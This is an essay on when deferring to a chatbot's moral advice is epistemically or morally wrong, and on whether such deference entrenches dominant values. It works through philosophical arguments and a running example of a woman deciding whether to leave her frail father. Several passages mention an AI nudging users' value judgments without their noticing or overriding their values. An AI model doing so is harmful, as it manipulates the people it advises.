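# When is it wrong to defer to AI moral advice, and does deferring entrench dominant values?

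## What it means to defer to an AI on a moral question

Moral deference means accepting a moral claim, or acting on it, because a source asserts it rather than because one understands the reasons for it. Philosophers have argued for about two decades over whether adults should do this, and for most of that time they had in mind a human source, such as a friend, a priest or a professor. Many people now put moral questions instead to chatbots, which run on large language models that learn to produce text from very large amounts of it. Philosophers and psychologists have begun to ask whether the same arguments apply to AI.

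Suppose Joan has been offered a job abroad, but her father is getting frail and expects her to look after him at home, as he once looked after his own mother. After weeks of indecision, she describes the situation to a chatbot and asks what she ought to do. The chatbot replies that it would not be wrong to take the job, provided she arranges care for her father before she leaves. Joan accepts this and signs the contract. She has accepted a moral verdict, which is a statement that an act is right, wrong or permissible, or that someone ought to do it.

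Joan is invented, but requests like hers are fairly common. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 for *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). It kept about 639,000 of them so as to count each user once, and a classifier found that in about 6% of these, people asked what they specifically should do in their own lives. "Should I take the job" and "should I move halfway across the world" are close to Anthropic's examples.

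That 6% is not a count of moral questions. Ethics was one of nine topics, and each conversation was counted only under its most prominent topic, so Joan's would probably have been counted under careers or relationships. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) reports a much smaller check on how often requests for advice involve a clash of values. It covers 10,000 opening messages from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Only 92 of them sought advice, and 23 of those involved a conflict between values of quite different kinds. That 25% share is a rough estimate (the 95% interval runs from 17% to 35%), and it leaves out any conflicts that come up later in a conversation.

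The share of people who seek this kind of help from AI is higher than the share of conversations that involve it, as one would expect. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) describes a survey of 2,000 adults in which 31% of regular users said they used these systems for personal and emotional support, including help with decisions. Company figures need some caution because the companies choose what to release. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, a Stanford researcher told Guo, "There is no independent source to corroborate it."

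Asking is also not the same as deferring. Anthropic concedes that it cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

### What counts as deferring

Suppose Joan accepts the verdict because the chatbot has facts she lacks: how quickly her father's illness tends to progress, what home care costs, and how often the new job would let her fly back. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, calls this impure deference, where one person relies on another's word in a moral matter only because the other has much more non-moral information. It looks a lot like asking a doctor, and few philosophers object to it.

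Moral deference is pure when a person relies on the source's moral judgment rather than on its greater knowledge of non-moral facts. Joan defers purely if she would still want the verdict after learning every fact behind it, because she can't settle how much her father's expectation should weigh against her own plans. Nearly all the philosophical dispute is about pure deference. In practice it may be hard to identify, because a chatbot's reply usually mixes the facts with the weighing, and Joan may not know which she is relying on.

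A person can believe an AI's moral verdict without acting on it, or act on it without believing it. Joan might come to believe that leaving is permissible and stay anyway. Or she might sign without believing anything new, because the employer wants an answer by Friday and following the chatbot would end her dithering. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, and also separate beliefs about the facts from value judgments. Their example is a man deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI could leave him thinking that the forest is scrubland. It could nudge him, without his noticing, into ranking economic needs above the trees. Or he could be clear about the facts and his own values but run short of time and submit an AI-drafted public comment that doesn't express his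 position. Joan would be in this last situation if she had the chatbot write the message to her father and it came out colder than she is.

Sharma and colleagues judge deference by whether the person ends up believing something false, making value judgments that are not really hers, or acting against her values. They do not treat deference as harmful in itself, since children defer to parents and adults sometimes hand over authority willingly.

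It also matters how long someone keeps deferring. In *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, Knutzen asks us to imagine learning about arctic foxes from someone else. Nothing seems wrong if, twenty years later, we still cite that person as our reason for believing how far the foxes range. But it does seem disappointing if that person's word is still our only reason for believing that hunting the foxes to extinction is wrong. Knutzen concludes that sustaining a moral belief by deference is generally worse than forming one that way. He also thinks that forming one that way needs some urgency to excuse it, since a person with time to spare can suspend belief and keep thinking. Joan's Friday deadline might be enough of an excuse this week, but it would not explain why, ten years later, her only reason for her choice was still that a chatbot approved it.

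Deference comes in degrees. Joan might already have leaned towards going, for reasons of her own, and decided to go because the verdict agreed. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, call deference partial when another's word is one reason for a belief alongside others. They note that philosophers disagree about whether deference requires the testimony to override all competing reasons. For chatbots it seems sensible to count the partial cases, because few people are likely to start with no view and many have also asked somebody else. In the Anthropic sample, 22% mentioned that they had also turned to family, friends, professionals or other sources.

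Being convinced by someone is different from deferring to them. When a physicist tells her students that there are more than four phases of matter, they take her word for it. Landes and colleagues contrast this with a friend who talks you out of buying a downhill mountain bike by reminding you that you only want it for five flat, paved miles to work. You can see the point for yourself, and would even if you didn't trust the friend. Suppose the chatbot's reply to Joan mentions that her father has never expected anything of her brother, and she realises that what troubled her was the unfairness of the demand, not the thought of leaving. She has changed her mind with the chatbot's help without deferring to it.

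In that version, Joan has gained some moral understanding, which means she grasps why a moral claim is true and can apply those reasons to new cases. If a cousin later faces a similar choice but once promised to stay, Joan can work out what difference the promise makes. Fileva compares this kind of testimony to a ladder that one kicks away after climbing it. She also points out that if the adviser later changed her mind, that alone would not shake the belief of someone who had understood the reasons. This gives a usable test, because if Joan asks the chatbot the same question next week, gets the opposite verdict and changes her view to match, she was deferring.

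The test concerns what Joan does, not what the reply contains, because she can scroll past even excellent reasons to the last line. Landes and colleagues ran three experiments on whether people weigh the reasons or skip to the verdict.

### Epistemic and moral wrongness

Someone who calls Joan's deference wrong could be making either of two charges. The epistemic charge is that her belief is badly supported, either because the chatbot is no better at moral questions than she is, or because it is better but she has no good grounds for thinking so. The moral charge is that she ought not to form or act on a moral belief in this way, however well supported it is, so proof that the chatbot is reliable would not answer it. In the Google Morals thought experiment, a moral search engine never errs, which removes the epistemic charge and leaves only the moral one.

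A belief may be well supported and still be wrong to adopt. Fileva gives an everyday example. An editor asks her to review a manuscript. She is qualified to judge it, but she knows that the second reviewer is in a better position to do so. Copying the second reviewer's verdict would be a sound way to get an accurate belief about the manuscript, but it would still be wrong, because the editor asked for her judgment.

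Fileva thinks the moral charge is more common and more plausible than the epistemic one. Against the epistemic charge, she argues that we can learn from testimony without certified moral experts. We only need to know people we can justifiably see as more reliable than ourselves, and most of us do. This argument is persuasive for a wise aunt whom one has watched deal with forty years of family trouble, but less persuasive for a chatbot that Joan has used mainly for recipes and emails. The epistemic charge may well deserve more attention for AI than it gets in the older literature, where the adviser is usually a person the deferrer knows.

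The epistemic charge also involves perceived reliability and higher-order evidence. Perceived reliability is how likely a person thinks a source is to be right, which may differ from how often it is right. Joan has only perceived reliability to act on. Higher-order evidence is evidence about how well one has judged a question, rather than about the question itself. If Joan notices that she favours staying whenever she has just spoken to her father and going whenever she has just spoken to the recruiter, she has learned that her judgment on the matter is unsteady, though nothing new about what she owes him. That unsteadiness might be a reason to look for help.

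Pessimists about moral deference hold that it is distinctively problematic, at least presumptively, while optimists hold that it is no more problematic in principle than other kinds of deference. Nobody objects if Joan, out of mere laziness, lets a friend work out the tip in a restaurant. But Fileva maintains that it is not fine for Joan to let the friend work out a moral question in the same spirit, and that she should at least try to reason it through first.

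Philosophers differ considerably in how strongly they mean "wrong". Hills, in *Moral Testimony*, asks whether trusting pure moral testimony is unacceptable or merely less than ideal, and whether the reasons against it are moral, epistemic or both. Covaci (2019) looks for something bad about deference that is non-epistemic and *pro tanto*, meaning that it counts against deferring but can be outweighed. Fileva describes moral deference as guilty until proven innocent. Knutzen also defends a presumption against deference that people can override, and he adds that some unease may reasonably remain even when a person was right to defer, much as someone who justifiably harms another may still owe an apology.

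On these moderate views, a case where deferring was the best option does not refute the pessimist. But given such cases, a pessimist who wants to say that Joan acted wrongly must consider her deadline, the stakes for her father, and how much thinking she had already done.

### Three things people call "dominant values"

Suppose most people in Joan's country think a grown child should care for a frail parent at home. Their view is an example of majority values, which are the values most common in a stated population. The choice of population matters because a different view might be most common among the chatbot's users or worldwide.

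Suppose also that the people who run the country's companies, ministries and universities mostly moved away from their parents to get those positions, and that they think well of others who do the same. Dominant values, in the strict sense, are those favoured by the groups with the most social power. They can differ from the most common values, as they do in Joan's country.

Joan described her situation to the chatbot without saying what she values, and it replied that leaving would not be wrong. A model's default values are the ones its advice expresses when the user has stated none. In this story, the chatbot's defaults match the values of the powerful and conflict with those of the majority, though another model might have advised her to stay.

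These are easy to confuse. If a study shows that a model's answers differ from what most people in some country think, that doesn't establish that the answers reflect the elite's values, because they might not match any particular group's. Joan's own values are a separate matter. Sharma and colleagues worry that when users delegate moral judgments, the AI's values may override theirs, and this could happen whether the AI's values were those of the elite, the majority or neither.

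Advice reproduces values when it expresses them. The reply to Joan does this if it puts a career ahead of a parent's expectation, as many films and job advertisements do. Advice entrenches values when it makes them more widespread or harder to revise, which is a stronger claim and needs different evidence. If Joan already believed that careers come first, the reply didn't spread that value, though it may have made her less willing to hear her father out. If she used to agree with her father and now doesn't, one more person holds the value. To show entrenchment on any scale, researchers would have to compare what many people believe, and how readily they reconsider it, with and without the advice.

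Entrenchment also differs from correlated error, in which many people are wrong on the same question because they relied on the same source. A million people could get the same mistaken verdict from a model in March, then drop it when they ask again in April after the company has fixed the model, so their error would be correlated but not entrenched. Advice could also entrench a correct value by making it very hard to dislodge.

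### Why there are two questions

When is it wrong, epistemically or morally, for someone in Joan's position to accept a chatbot's moral verdict? Answering this requires a judgment about the person and her reasons. Whether many people's reliance on a few such systems entrenches dominant values is a separate question about cause and effect across a society.

Whether it is wrong to defer to an AI and whether deferring entrenches dominant values are separate questions. Joan could defer wrongly, out of laziness and without evidence, to a chatbot with eccentric values that no powerful group shares, and this would not entrench dominant values. Or every user could defer for good reasons to a system that really is more reliable than they are, and together they could still cause one outlook to crowd out the rest, though no individual had done anything wrong. Dominant values could even become entrenched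 without any deference, if chatbots convinced millions of people with good reasons for one side of a question and seldom mentioned the other side.

The conclusion that deference entrenches dominant values depends on several further empirical claims: that people do defer, that the defaults they defer to match the values of powerful groups, that the main systems give similar answers, and that the effect lasts.

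The second question may still bear on the first. Fileva argues that the problem with moral deference lies partly in the believer's role in a moral community, not just in her own state of mind, so on her view what happens to the community bears on what Joan should do. Inequality could also connect the two questions. Perhaps Joan feels unsure partly because people like her are used to having their moral opinions dismissed, and perhaps the chatbot strikes her as reliable partly because it sounds like the people who dismiss them. If so, her doubt and her trust would both be poor grounds for deferring, although they seemed to justify it.

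## The case for deferring when one is unsure and the adviser is more reliable

Optimists about moral deference usually start with the people a decision affects. If Joan misjudges what she owes her father, he suffers much of the harm, and her having worked it out for herself is little comfort to him. Enoch (2014) bases the best-known argument for moral deference on this point in *A defense of moral deference*.

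### Enoch's argument from moral risk

Enoch describes an Israeli who at first thinks a war is justified whenever fighting breaks out. Within a couple of weeks he often becomes much more critical of the war and ashamed of his earlier view. His colleague Alon makes the same criticisms from the first day. When a new war starts, the man reads up on the facts and thinks his side is broadly in the right, but Alon tells him the war is wrong. The man has to cast the deciding vote on funding it. Enoch thinks he should believe Alon and vote against the funding.

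Dowding (2023), in *Ethical Expertise and Moral Authority*, quotes the case at length to criticise it. The man has good evidence that Alon is more likely than he is to be right about such wars. Enoch stipulates that Alon knows no non-moral facts that the man lacks, so the deference is purely moral. If the man votes on his own judgment anyway, he exposes other people to a needlessly high risk of being wronged. That would violate a duty stated in Enoch's abstract, posted under the title *Moral Deference*, to minimise the risk of our own wrongdoing, at least when everything else is equal. Enoch concludes that deferring to a moral expert is sometimes admirable and even morally required.

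Alon's record is higher-order evidence. It shows how badly the man judges wars in their first fortnight, but it isn't evidence about the new war itself. Dowding notes that the man doesn't seem unsure about the war at first, and becomes unsure only because he knows that Alon disagrees and has been right before. So the argument applies to people who feel confident as well as to people like Joan, who has dithered for weeks.

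Knutzen reads Enoch as saying that people more or less must defer whenever they reasonably believe that doing so will make their moral beliefs more accurate. He finds that too sweeping, but he agrees that refusing to defer to someone better placed can be reckless.

### Working the numbers

Suppose Joan faces a hundred moral decisions, each with two options, and would get 60 right on her own. An adviser would get 80 right. If she always follows the adviser, her wrong decisions fall from 40 to 20. On Enoch's premise, the reason to defer is that it avoids 20 wrong decisions.

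This assumes that she knows both figures. If the adviser in fact gets only 50 right, deferring raises her wrong decisions from 40 to 50. But she doesn't need to be certain. If she thinks the adviser gets either 80 or 50 right, deferring lowers her expected number of wrong decisions as long as she puts the probability of 80 above one third. She still needs a sound way to estimate that probability.

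The calculation also treats every mistake as equally serious. Perhaps Joan's own mistakes are mostly small, like a forgotten visit or a sharp word, while the adviser's are mostly large. Deferring reduces the expected amount of wrong only if

(1 − *a*) × *s* < (1 − *p*) × *t*

where *a* and *p* are the chances that the adviser and the person are right, and *s* and *t* are the average seriousness of the adviser's mistakes and the person's. With the figures above, deferring stops paying once the adviser's mistakes are on average twice as bad as Joan's.

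Finally, each question must have one correct answer. If Joan may either go or stay, neither choice wrongs her father, so deferring can't reduce the risk of wronging him. And if the answer depends partly on how much the career means to her, an adviser who is right about most people could be wrong about her. Enoch doesn't think he needs to assume objective moral facts. In his story, a judgment counts as correct if it matches the one the man himself reaches a few weeks later.

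Dowding objects to that standard. He agrees that the man should vote with Alon, but he thinks the case shows much less than Enoch wants, because Alon has only predicted what the man will think once the patriotic mood passes. So the man is trusting Alon's calmness, not his superior moral knowledge, and he remains the judge of how good Alon's judgments are. Dowding adds that the man can judge this only if he can still reach later judgments that don't depend on having accepted Alon's earlier ones.

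This objection doesn't change how the man should vote. Even if Alon's advantage is a cool head, the man should still rely on Alon's judgment, because the reason Alon is right makes no difference to the people at risk. But the objection does matter for how anyone could build up a record like Alon's. If Joan follows a chatbot's verdict and then spends a month talking the decision over with the same chatbot, her later approval is weak evidence that the verdict was right.

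### Advisers who are not moral experts

Sreenivasan (2015), in *A Plea for Moral Deference*, responds to the common objection that there are no moral experts to defer to. Even if every normal adult could in principle work out every moral truth, which Sreenivasan grants for the sake of argument, it doesn't follow that all adults have learned equally much. Children should defer to their elders because their elders have learned more, and it would be strange if that gap closed on the day the child came of age.

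Sreenivasan's own example is deliberately ordinary. A poor cousin from the country needs somewhere to stay in town for a job interview. The host has a tiny apartment and a baby, so he could offer the floor, pay for a modest hotel, or find a friend with more room. He has no idea whether generosity requires him to pay for the hotel, so he asks Gina, whom he knows to be a model of generosity. She tells him that paying would be excessive and that the friend's couch is fine, though he can offer his own floor as well so that the cousin doesn't feel brushed off. The host accepts this simply because Gina is reliable about generosity. Sreenivasan sees nothing wrong with his deference, whereas many defenders of deference concede that it is somewhat tainted and try to excuse it.

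He adds two practical conditions. There must be time to ask, and someone who knows the answer must be both available and known to the person asking. A chatbot is available at any hour, which helps with the time and availability requirements. It doesn't help with the requirement that the adviser be known, since Joan has no history with the chatbot like the one the host has with Gina.

Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, gives two reasons why another person might judge better than Joan does. One is bias. In one of Sliwa's cases, Susan's friends are playing pranks on a new girl, and Susan can't tell whether this is teasing or bullying. She knows that she is inclined to excuse her friends, but not how far to correct for it, and she might overreact to harmless jokes. It is better to ask someone who doesn't share the bias. The other reason is skill. Sliwa compares spotting unfairness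 to reading an X-ray. People learn to tell the tricky cases apart by seeing many of them, and some people's backgrounds have given them more practice at spotting unfairness.

Dowding doubts that such cases involve deference. In another case, Tom and Sara are planning a wedding and ask a friend whether they may request more money from Tom's parents, who are richer than Sara's. Dowding suspects that people in this position often want to know how the parents will react, or want reassurance about something they have half decided, and that they then find their own reasons. Sliwa anticipates part of this objection by noting that the couple might know Tom's parents would happily pay and still wonder whether it would be reasonable to ask. That seems right, and it shows that the friend has a moral question to answer. An invented case can't show whether couples like this take the answer on trust or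 think it over, because that is an empirical question.

*Moral Reasons for Moral Beliefs* (Reisner and Van Weelden, 2015) describes a case closer to an AI adviser. Gillian is shipwrecked on an island whose inhabitants are at war with each other and with all visitors. She has to decide within moments whether to shoot a man who may mean her no harm, and she expects more such decisions. She can take either a device that reads her state of mind and shows a moral expert's belief about her situation on her glasses, or a pill that speeds up her reasoning so that she instantly reaches the view she would have reached with plenty of time. The expert's beliefs are more likely to be true than even her considered ones. Reisner and Van Weelden think she should clearly take the device, and they find it puzzling that pessimists seem committed to recommending the pill.

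They say this verdict assumes that acting on true moral beliefs makes right action more likely, and that Gillian acts on what she believes. They also require each of an expert's moral beliefs to be significantly more likely to be true than a non-expert's, so being right more often overall isn't enough. An adviser that gets 80 questions in 100 right might do very well on promises but no better than chance on what grown children owe their parents, which is what Joan is asking about.

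### Whether moral testimony is a special case

McShane (2019), in *Against epistemic pessimism about moral testimony*, defends what she calls the No Difference Thesis, which holds that, in principle, moral testimony passes on justification just as other testimony does. She rejects the view of some pessimists that even a reliable source cannot pass on justification for a moral belief as it can for a belief about the weather. Her main argument is that all the major theories of testimony support her thesis.

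Those theories are of two kinds. Reductionists hold that we are justified in believing what someone tells us only if we have independent reasons to think the speaker reliable. Non-reductionists hold that we may believe what we hear by default, unless we have reasons for doubt. Neither condition is restricted to particular subjects. If good evidence of a friend's reliability justifies believing her about train times, a reductionist must explain why equally good evidence about her moral judgment wouldn't justify believing her about Tom's parents. A non-reductionist must explain why the default doesn't extend to morality. McShane considers five such explanations and finds that they all fail.

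This is a good argument against one version of the epistemic charge. But the thesis treats moral testimony like other testimony, and other testimony can be poor. On a reductionist view, Joan still needs evidence that this chatbot is reliable about this sort of question. On a non-reductionist view, we may trust what people tell us by default, but that default was meant for human speakers, and it is far from obvious that it extends to a language model. The thesis also does not address the moral charge.

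### Cases where deference looks bad

Pessimists, in turn, cite the case of Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat, realises that it raises moral issues, and takes a trustworthy friend's word that it is wrong instead of thinking any further. In a worse case from Sliwa, Sam sees a child drowning in a lake, can't decide whether saving the child is worth ruining an expensive new suit, and phones a friend for advice. He follows the advice and saves the child, but something is badly wrong with Sam.

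Sliwa blames Sam's ignorance rather than his deference, since an adult ought to know the answer to that question without making a phone call. In other troubling cases, she blames the controversy around the question or an ulterior motive for asking. Fileva reports a fuller version of the argument by Groll and Decker (2014), who say that people like Sam lack "normal" moral knowledge. Such a gap is troubling outside morality too. If a man believes that two plus two is four only because somebody told him, we worry about his reasoning, but we don't conclude that arithmetical testimony poses a special problem. Groll and Decker hold that someone can function perfectly well as an agent while relying on testimony for knowledge that isn't of this normal kind.

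Fileva has two replies. First, people are uneasy about deference on complex and fraught moral questions as well as obvious ones, and ignorance of the obvious can't explain their unease about the complex ones. Second, we expect moral agents to have normal knowledge and also to use their own capacity for moral reasoning, while we don't expect people to work out restaurant tips for themselves. Lewis (2020) similarly argues that the parallels with troubling non-moral deference, even taken together, don't explain every troubling case of moral deference.

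The first reply seems strong. The second may be right, but it comes close to restating the asymmetry that Groll and Decker deny, and it needs an explanation of why we should expect this of people.

Fileva also suggests that Sliwa faces a dilemma. Relying on testimony about an uncontroversial question shows a defect in the person, and Sliwa herself thinks that relying on it about a controversial question is a problem, as it would be in any field. Sliwa's everyday cases suggest that relying on testimony can be acceptable when a question, such as how to split the cost of a wedding, is hard for the person facing it but not publicly disputed. Joan's question is less clear-cut because, although the details are peculiar to her, societies disagree about whether grown children must look after frail parents at home. If her uncertainty is about that, then on Sliwa's own account she should be wary of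 settling it by relying on anyone's testimony.

### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Once Joan has a reliable verdict, she still has to decide what to do with her own reasons. According to the pre-emption view, an authority's verdict should replace them, so she would stop weighing her father's expectation against her career and believe what the authority says. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, sets out this view for AI systems that are demonstrably better placed than their users. The paper covers expert fields such as medicine and finance, not moral advice, but the same reasoning can be applied there.

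The main argument for pre-emption rests on track records. If a source reliably outperforms you, mixing in your own judgment can only make the result worse. On the earlier figures, if Joan's mistakes and the adviser's are unrelated, they will both be right in 48 decisions out of 100 and both wrong in 8. They disagree in the other 44, where the adviser is right 32 times and Joan 12 times. If she always goes with the adviser, she gets 80 right, but if she backs herself in a random half of the disagreements, she gets 70.

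Lange thinks three standard objections to pre-emption are stronger when the authority is an AI. First, authorities can miss reasons that a layperson has, and an AI's impressive record may lead users to assume it has already considered theirs. Second, pre-emption can trap people in a bad epistemic community, and Lange argues that an AI gives fewer signs of going wrong than a human does, because it shows no hesitation or self-doubt. Third, pre-emption cuts people off from their own grounds for belief without supplying new ones. A doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of an AI's diagnosis may not know which features of the scan produced it.

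The last two objections apply less to a chatbot than to a system that returns a bare diagnosis, because chatbots often hedge and give reasons at length, though a fluent reason may not be what produced the verdict. The first objection applies directly to Joan. The chatbot has only what she typed to go on, so if she forgot to mention that she once promised her father she would stay, its verdict won't take the promise into account.

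Lange prefers a total-evidence view, on which the AI's output is one weighty reason that the user combines with her own. In his detailed version, she defers by default but withholds or revisits her deference in four situations:

- the question falls outside the field in which someone has validated the system;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees;
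- she has a reason of her own that the system plausibly didn't consider.

If Joan remembers the promise, she can either ask again with the promise included or weigh it herself against the verdict.

The general view is in some tension with this list. If the AI's output is only ever one reason among others, Joan's own reasons should always count for something. On the list, they count only when one of the exceptions applies, and otherwise she defers, which looks a lot like pre-emption with exceptions. But those exceptions may be what she needs. Suppose that in 10 of the 44 disagreements she can tell that the adviser missed something, and that she is right in 8 of those 10. If she overrides it in those 10 and follows it everywhere else, she gets 86 decisions right, compared with 80 if she always follows it. The gain depends on her ability to pick out those cases. If she overrides the adviser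 whenever she dislikes its verdict, she may well get fewer than 80 right.

### What an AI adviser would have to be like

Deferring to a chatbot can be justified even if it isn't wise and has no moral beliefs. Lange argues that authority can rest on reliability alone, and Enoch's argument depends only on who is more likely to be right. The optimists' case is quite demanding in other respects.

The case for deferring requires the chatbot to be better than the alternatives Joan has. Enoch's man must vote soon and Gillian has only seconds, but Joan may have longer. If another week of thought would take her from 60 right answers in 100 to 75, a chatbot that gets 80 right would add only 5 more, and thinking it through would also give her reasons of her own. If she has a friend like Gina who is right 85 times in 100, she should ask the friend instead.

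The chatbot must also be more reliable than Joan on questions like hers, without making mistakes so much graver than her own that they cancel the gain. And it must be free of whatever distorts her judgment. Alon is useful because he follows the same war as the man but isn't swayed by the public mood. A chatbot has no stake in Joan's salary, but it relies on her description of the case. If she writes to it just after a call with the recruiter, her question may contain the bias she hoped to escape, and the verdict may then repeat it.

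Finally, Joan needs good grounds for believing that these conditions hold. For expert fields, Lange asks for sustained accuracy in the domain, continual checks on it, and a way for users to notice when it fails. He thinks few current systems meet that standard, and he says the ones that come close are narrow tools, such as medical imaging systems that have gone through rigorous clinical validation.

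## The case that moral deference is defective even when the adviser is reliable

Even if an AI adviser met all of these conditions, and Joan had good grounds for believing that it did, many pessimists would still find something wrong with her taking its word on a moral question. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagines a moral search engine that Google releases as an app after its map app. A user who can't decide whether the taste of a steak outweighs the suffering of an animal types in the question and gets the answer. Hardly anyone minds depending on a phone to find a restaurant, but Howell thinks something is wrong with depending on one for moral beliefs.

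Howell grants optimists about moral deference that moral claims can be objectively true, that some people know many of these truths, and that a moral belief taken from a reliable source can meet the standards for knowledge we apply elsewhere. He also accepts that people should often defer, because otherwise they are likely to do something impermissible. But he argues that even if we knew that Google Morals, his imagined app for answering moral questions, was reliable, there would be something wrong, or at least less than ideal, about people who simply deferred to it. He finds the fault in the person rather than in the act of deferring, just as someone who has only a flathead screwdriver is right to use it on a cross-head screw, though it would have been better to have the proper tool.

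Howell uses a case with no outside adviser to argue that doubts about reliability can't fully explain why moral deference seems problematic. A man with amnesia who learns that he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie should probably believe it again. But if he has also forgotten his moral views and learns that he used to think abortion was wrong, it seems problematic for him to readopt that belief just because he once held it. Yet he has no reason to think his earlier self was lying or was a worse judge than he is now.

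### Missing understanding

The most popular explanation is that people who take a moral verdict on trust may know that it is true without understanding why. According to Hills, someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of why it is wrong and give one in her own words. She can also infer the verdict from the reasons and the reasons from the verdict, and do the same in similar cases.

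The chatbot told Joan that she could go if she arranged care for her father first. If the carer quits after six months, does Joan have to fly home or find another carer, or did she do all she owed him when she hired the first one? She could probably work this out if she understood why arranging care made it permissible to leave, but if she has only the verdict, she will have to ask again.

Lee, Robson and Sinclair, in *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence*, note that some philosophers treat moral deference as an epistemic fault, because people who defer don't know what justifies their belief. More of them treat it as a moral fault. An ideally virtuous person does the right thing for the reasons that make it right, and someone who defers doesn't have those reasons. Howell replies that someone who learned from a priest that lying is wrong can tell the truth because lying is wrong, and not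 because the priest said so. That is a good reason, but it doesn't include what makes lying wrong.

Fileva's more damaging objection is that people often lack understanding even when they judge for themselves. Many people think it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wrong to push a man in front of it to save the five. Philosophers have found it very hard to say what justifies the different verdicts, but few conclude that we shouldn't rely on our intuitions about the cases. If lacking understanding made a moral belief inappropriate, these beliefs would be inappropriate too.

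A defender of understanding could answer that an intuition is at least a response to the case. Joan may be unable to explain her feeling that it would be shabby to leave her father with strangers, but something about him and his situation prompted it. She can accept a verdict on trust without being moved by anything about him. The distinction seems fair, but a defender who draws it concedes that what matters is a person's moral sensibility, not her grasp of reasons.

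Two of Howell's invented characters support the same conclusion. Urkel knows moral theory thoroughly and can explain and defend any verdict once he has his premises. But he has no moral intuitions, so he has to ask Google Morals whether causing needless pain is bad. Ursula can't explain much and struggles to follow sophisticated explanations, but she reliably does the right thing and has the right feelings about it. Urkel has the abilities on Hills's list and Ursula lacks most of them, yet Urkel seems to be the one who is missing something.

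### Missing virtue

Howell himself thinks the trouble with deference is that it leaves a belief isolated from the rest of a person's character. He takes a roughly Aristotelian view of virtues. Generosity, for example, combines beliefs, feelings and a readiness to act, each of which strengthens the others. Testimony supplies only the belief. Someone can accept on good authority that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera, yet feel nothing when she hears it and have no wish to hear it again. Similarly, someone can accept that he ought to give money away, yet feel a selfish pang every time he does.

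Howell's clearest case is Gary the Googler, who wants to do right but doesn't trust his own judgment, so he looks up every moral question in an app and does what it recommends. Gary has one real virtue, his concern for getting things right. But if he gives to charity because the app recommends it, his gift reflects only that concern, not generosity.

If Joan takes the chatbot's word that it is all right for her to leave, she may still feel every Sunday that she has deserted her father. Or she may feel nothing for him, which would be worse. Her new belief may also not fit with her old ones. Suppose she has long thought badly of a colleague who moved away from a sick mother. If it is all right for Joan to leave, then either the colleague did nothing wrong or their situations differ in some relevant way. Joan can't tell which, because she doesn't know why it is all right for her to leave. Howell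 thinks this sort of incoherence makes it hard to predict what people will do and whom they will blame, and therefore hard to trust them.

Howell doesn't think all moral deference is equally bad. Someone who knows she shares her priest's values might ask the priest whether to lie to her parents about how they raised her, wanting only to know which of those values should take priority. Howell calls this derivative deference and finds it less troubling than foundational deference, where the person takes on a value she didn't hold before. Joan's case is hard to classify. She cares about her father and her work and wants to know how to balance them, which sounds derivative. But she never told the chatbot how much each matters to her. Its verdict will at least fit her feelings if it happens to weigh them as she does. Otherwise, she may have adopted a new ranking of career over family while thinking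 she was only getting help applying the values she already had.

Crisp (2014) also appeals to virtue, specifically practical wisdom. As Fileva reports his view, a fully virtuous person understands moral principles and how they apply to particular cases, and nobody gains that understanding by deferring. She objects that a way of forming beliefs can fall short of the wise person's without being inappropriate. People who rely on gut feeling and can't give reasons also fall short, but we generally allow that.

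She is right about this, but Howell and Crisp can accept it. Crisp, whom Lee and colleagues quote, claims only that judging on testimony is in certain cases "always worse, to some degree" than judging for oneself, and he allows that it may be better overall. So Joan could accept the whole virtue account and still be right to follow the chatbot. She would also have had some of the faults Howell describes before she asked it. For example, if she has no settled feelings about what she owes her father, refusing to consult anyone won't give her any.

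Crisp also argues that people who accept moral testimony hand over control of their moral sensibility and make their lives a little less autonomous. Fileva answers that they still choose whom to trust. She adds that people who defer on non-moral questions give up the same sort of control, and hardly anybody minds.

### Inauthenticity

Mogensen (2017) suggests that moral deference bothers us because it seems to conflict with being true to ourselves. Brick (2024), in *Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity*, tested this on members of the US public. In the first study, 451 people each read one of two stories about Eleanor, the meat-eater from Hills's example. In both stories, a trustworthy friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she becomes a vegetarian. She thinks the matter through first in one story and just believes the friend in the other.

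Participants rated their feelings about Eleanor on a five-point scale, averaging 3.60 when she thought for herself and 2.86 when she deferred. Their agreement that she was "being true to herself" fell further, from 3.82 to 2.50. In Brick's statistical model, these authenticity ratings accounted for about three quarters of the gap in feelings.

A second study, with 893 people after a comprehension check, used seven-point scales and added a question about cooking. When Eleanor took a friend's word that meat cooks best on a searing pan, her authenticity rating fell from 5.60 to 4.85, but people felt just as warmly towards her (4.94 in both versions). When she took the friend's word that eating meat is wrong, her authenticity rating fell from 5.09 to 3.59, and people felt less warmly towards her (4.11, down from 4.81).

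These results support Mogensen's explanation, though the disapproval is fairly mild. The neutral point in the second study was 4, so people were roughly indifferent to the Eleanor who deferred and liked the other one better. The studies covered only one moral question. And because each person gave both ratings in the same short survey, the model can't establish that a sense of inauthenticity made people like her less.

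Even if a concern for authenticity does explain our unease about moral deference, it's unclear what follows. Mogensen thinks the ideal of authenticity doesn't survive philosophical scrutiny, so we can discount unease that rests on it, which helps optimists about deference. Brick thinks this depends on what people mean by authenticity. They might mean being different from others, but it's hard to see why we should want people's moral beliefs to differ. They might instead suspect Eleanor of passing off someone else's opinion as her own. That would be bad, but people can defer without doing it. Joan, for example, could tell her father where she got the idea.

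Fileva rejects the authenticity account for a different reason. She holds that authenticity matters only once people have met their moral obligations, so it can't explain why we wouldn't always defer if that gave us the best chance of getting moral questions right. This seems correct. If Joan wrongs her father, the fact that she was true to herself in reaching the decision doesn't excuse her.

### Withdrawing from collective moral governance

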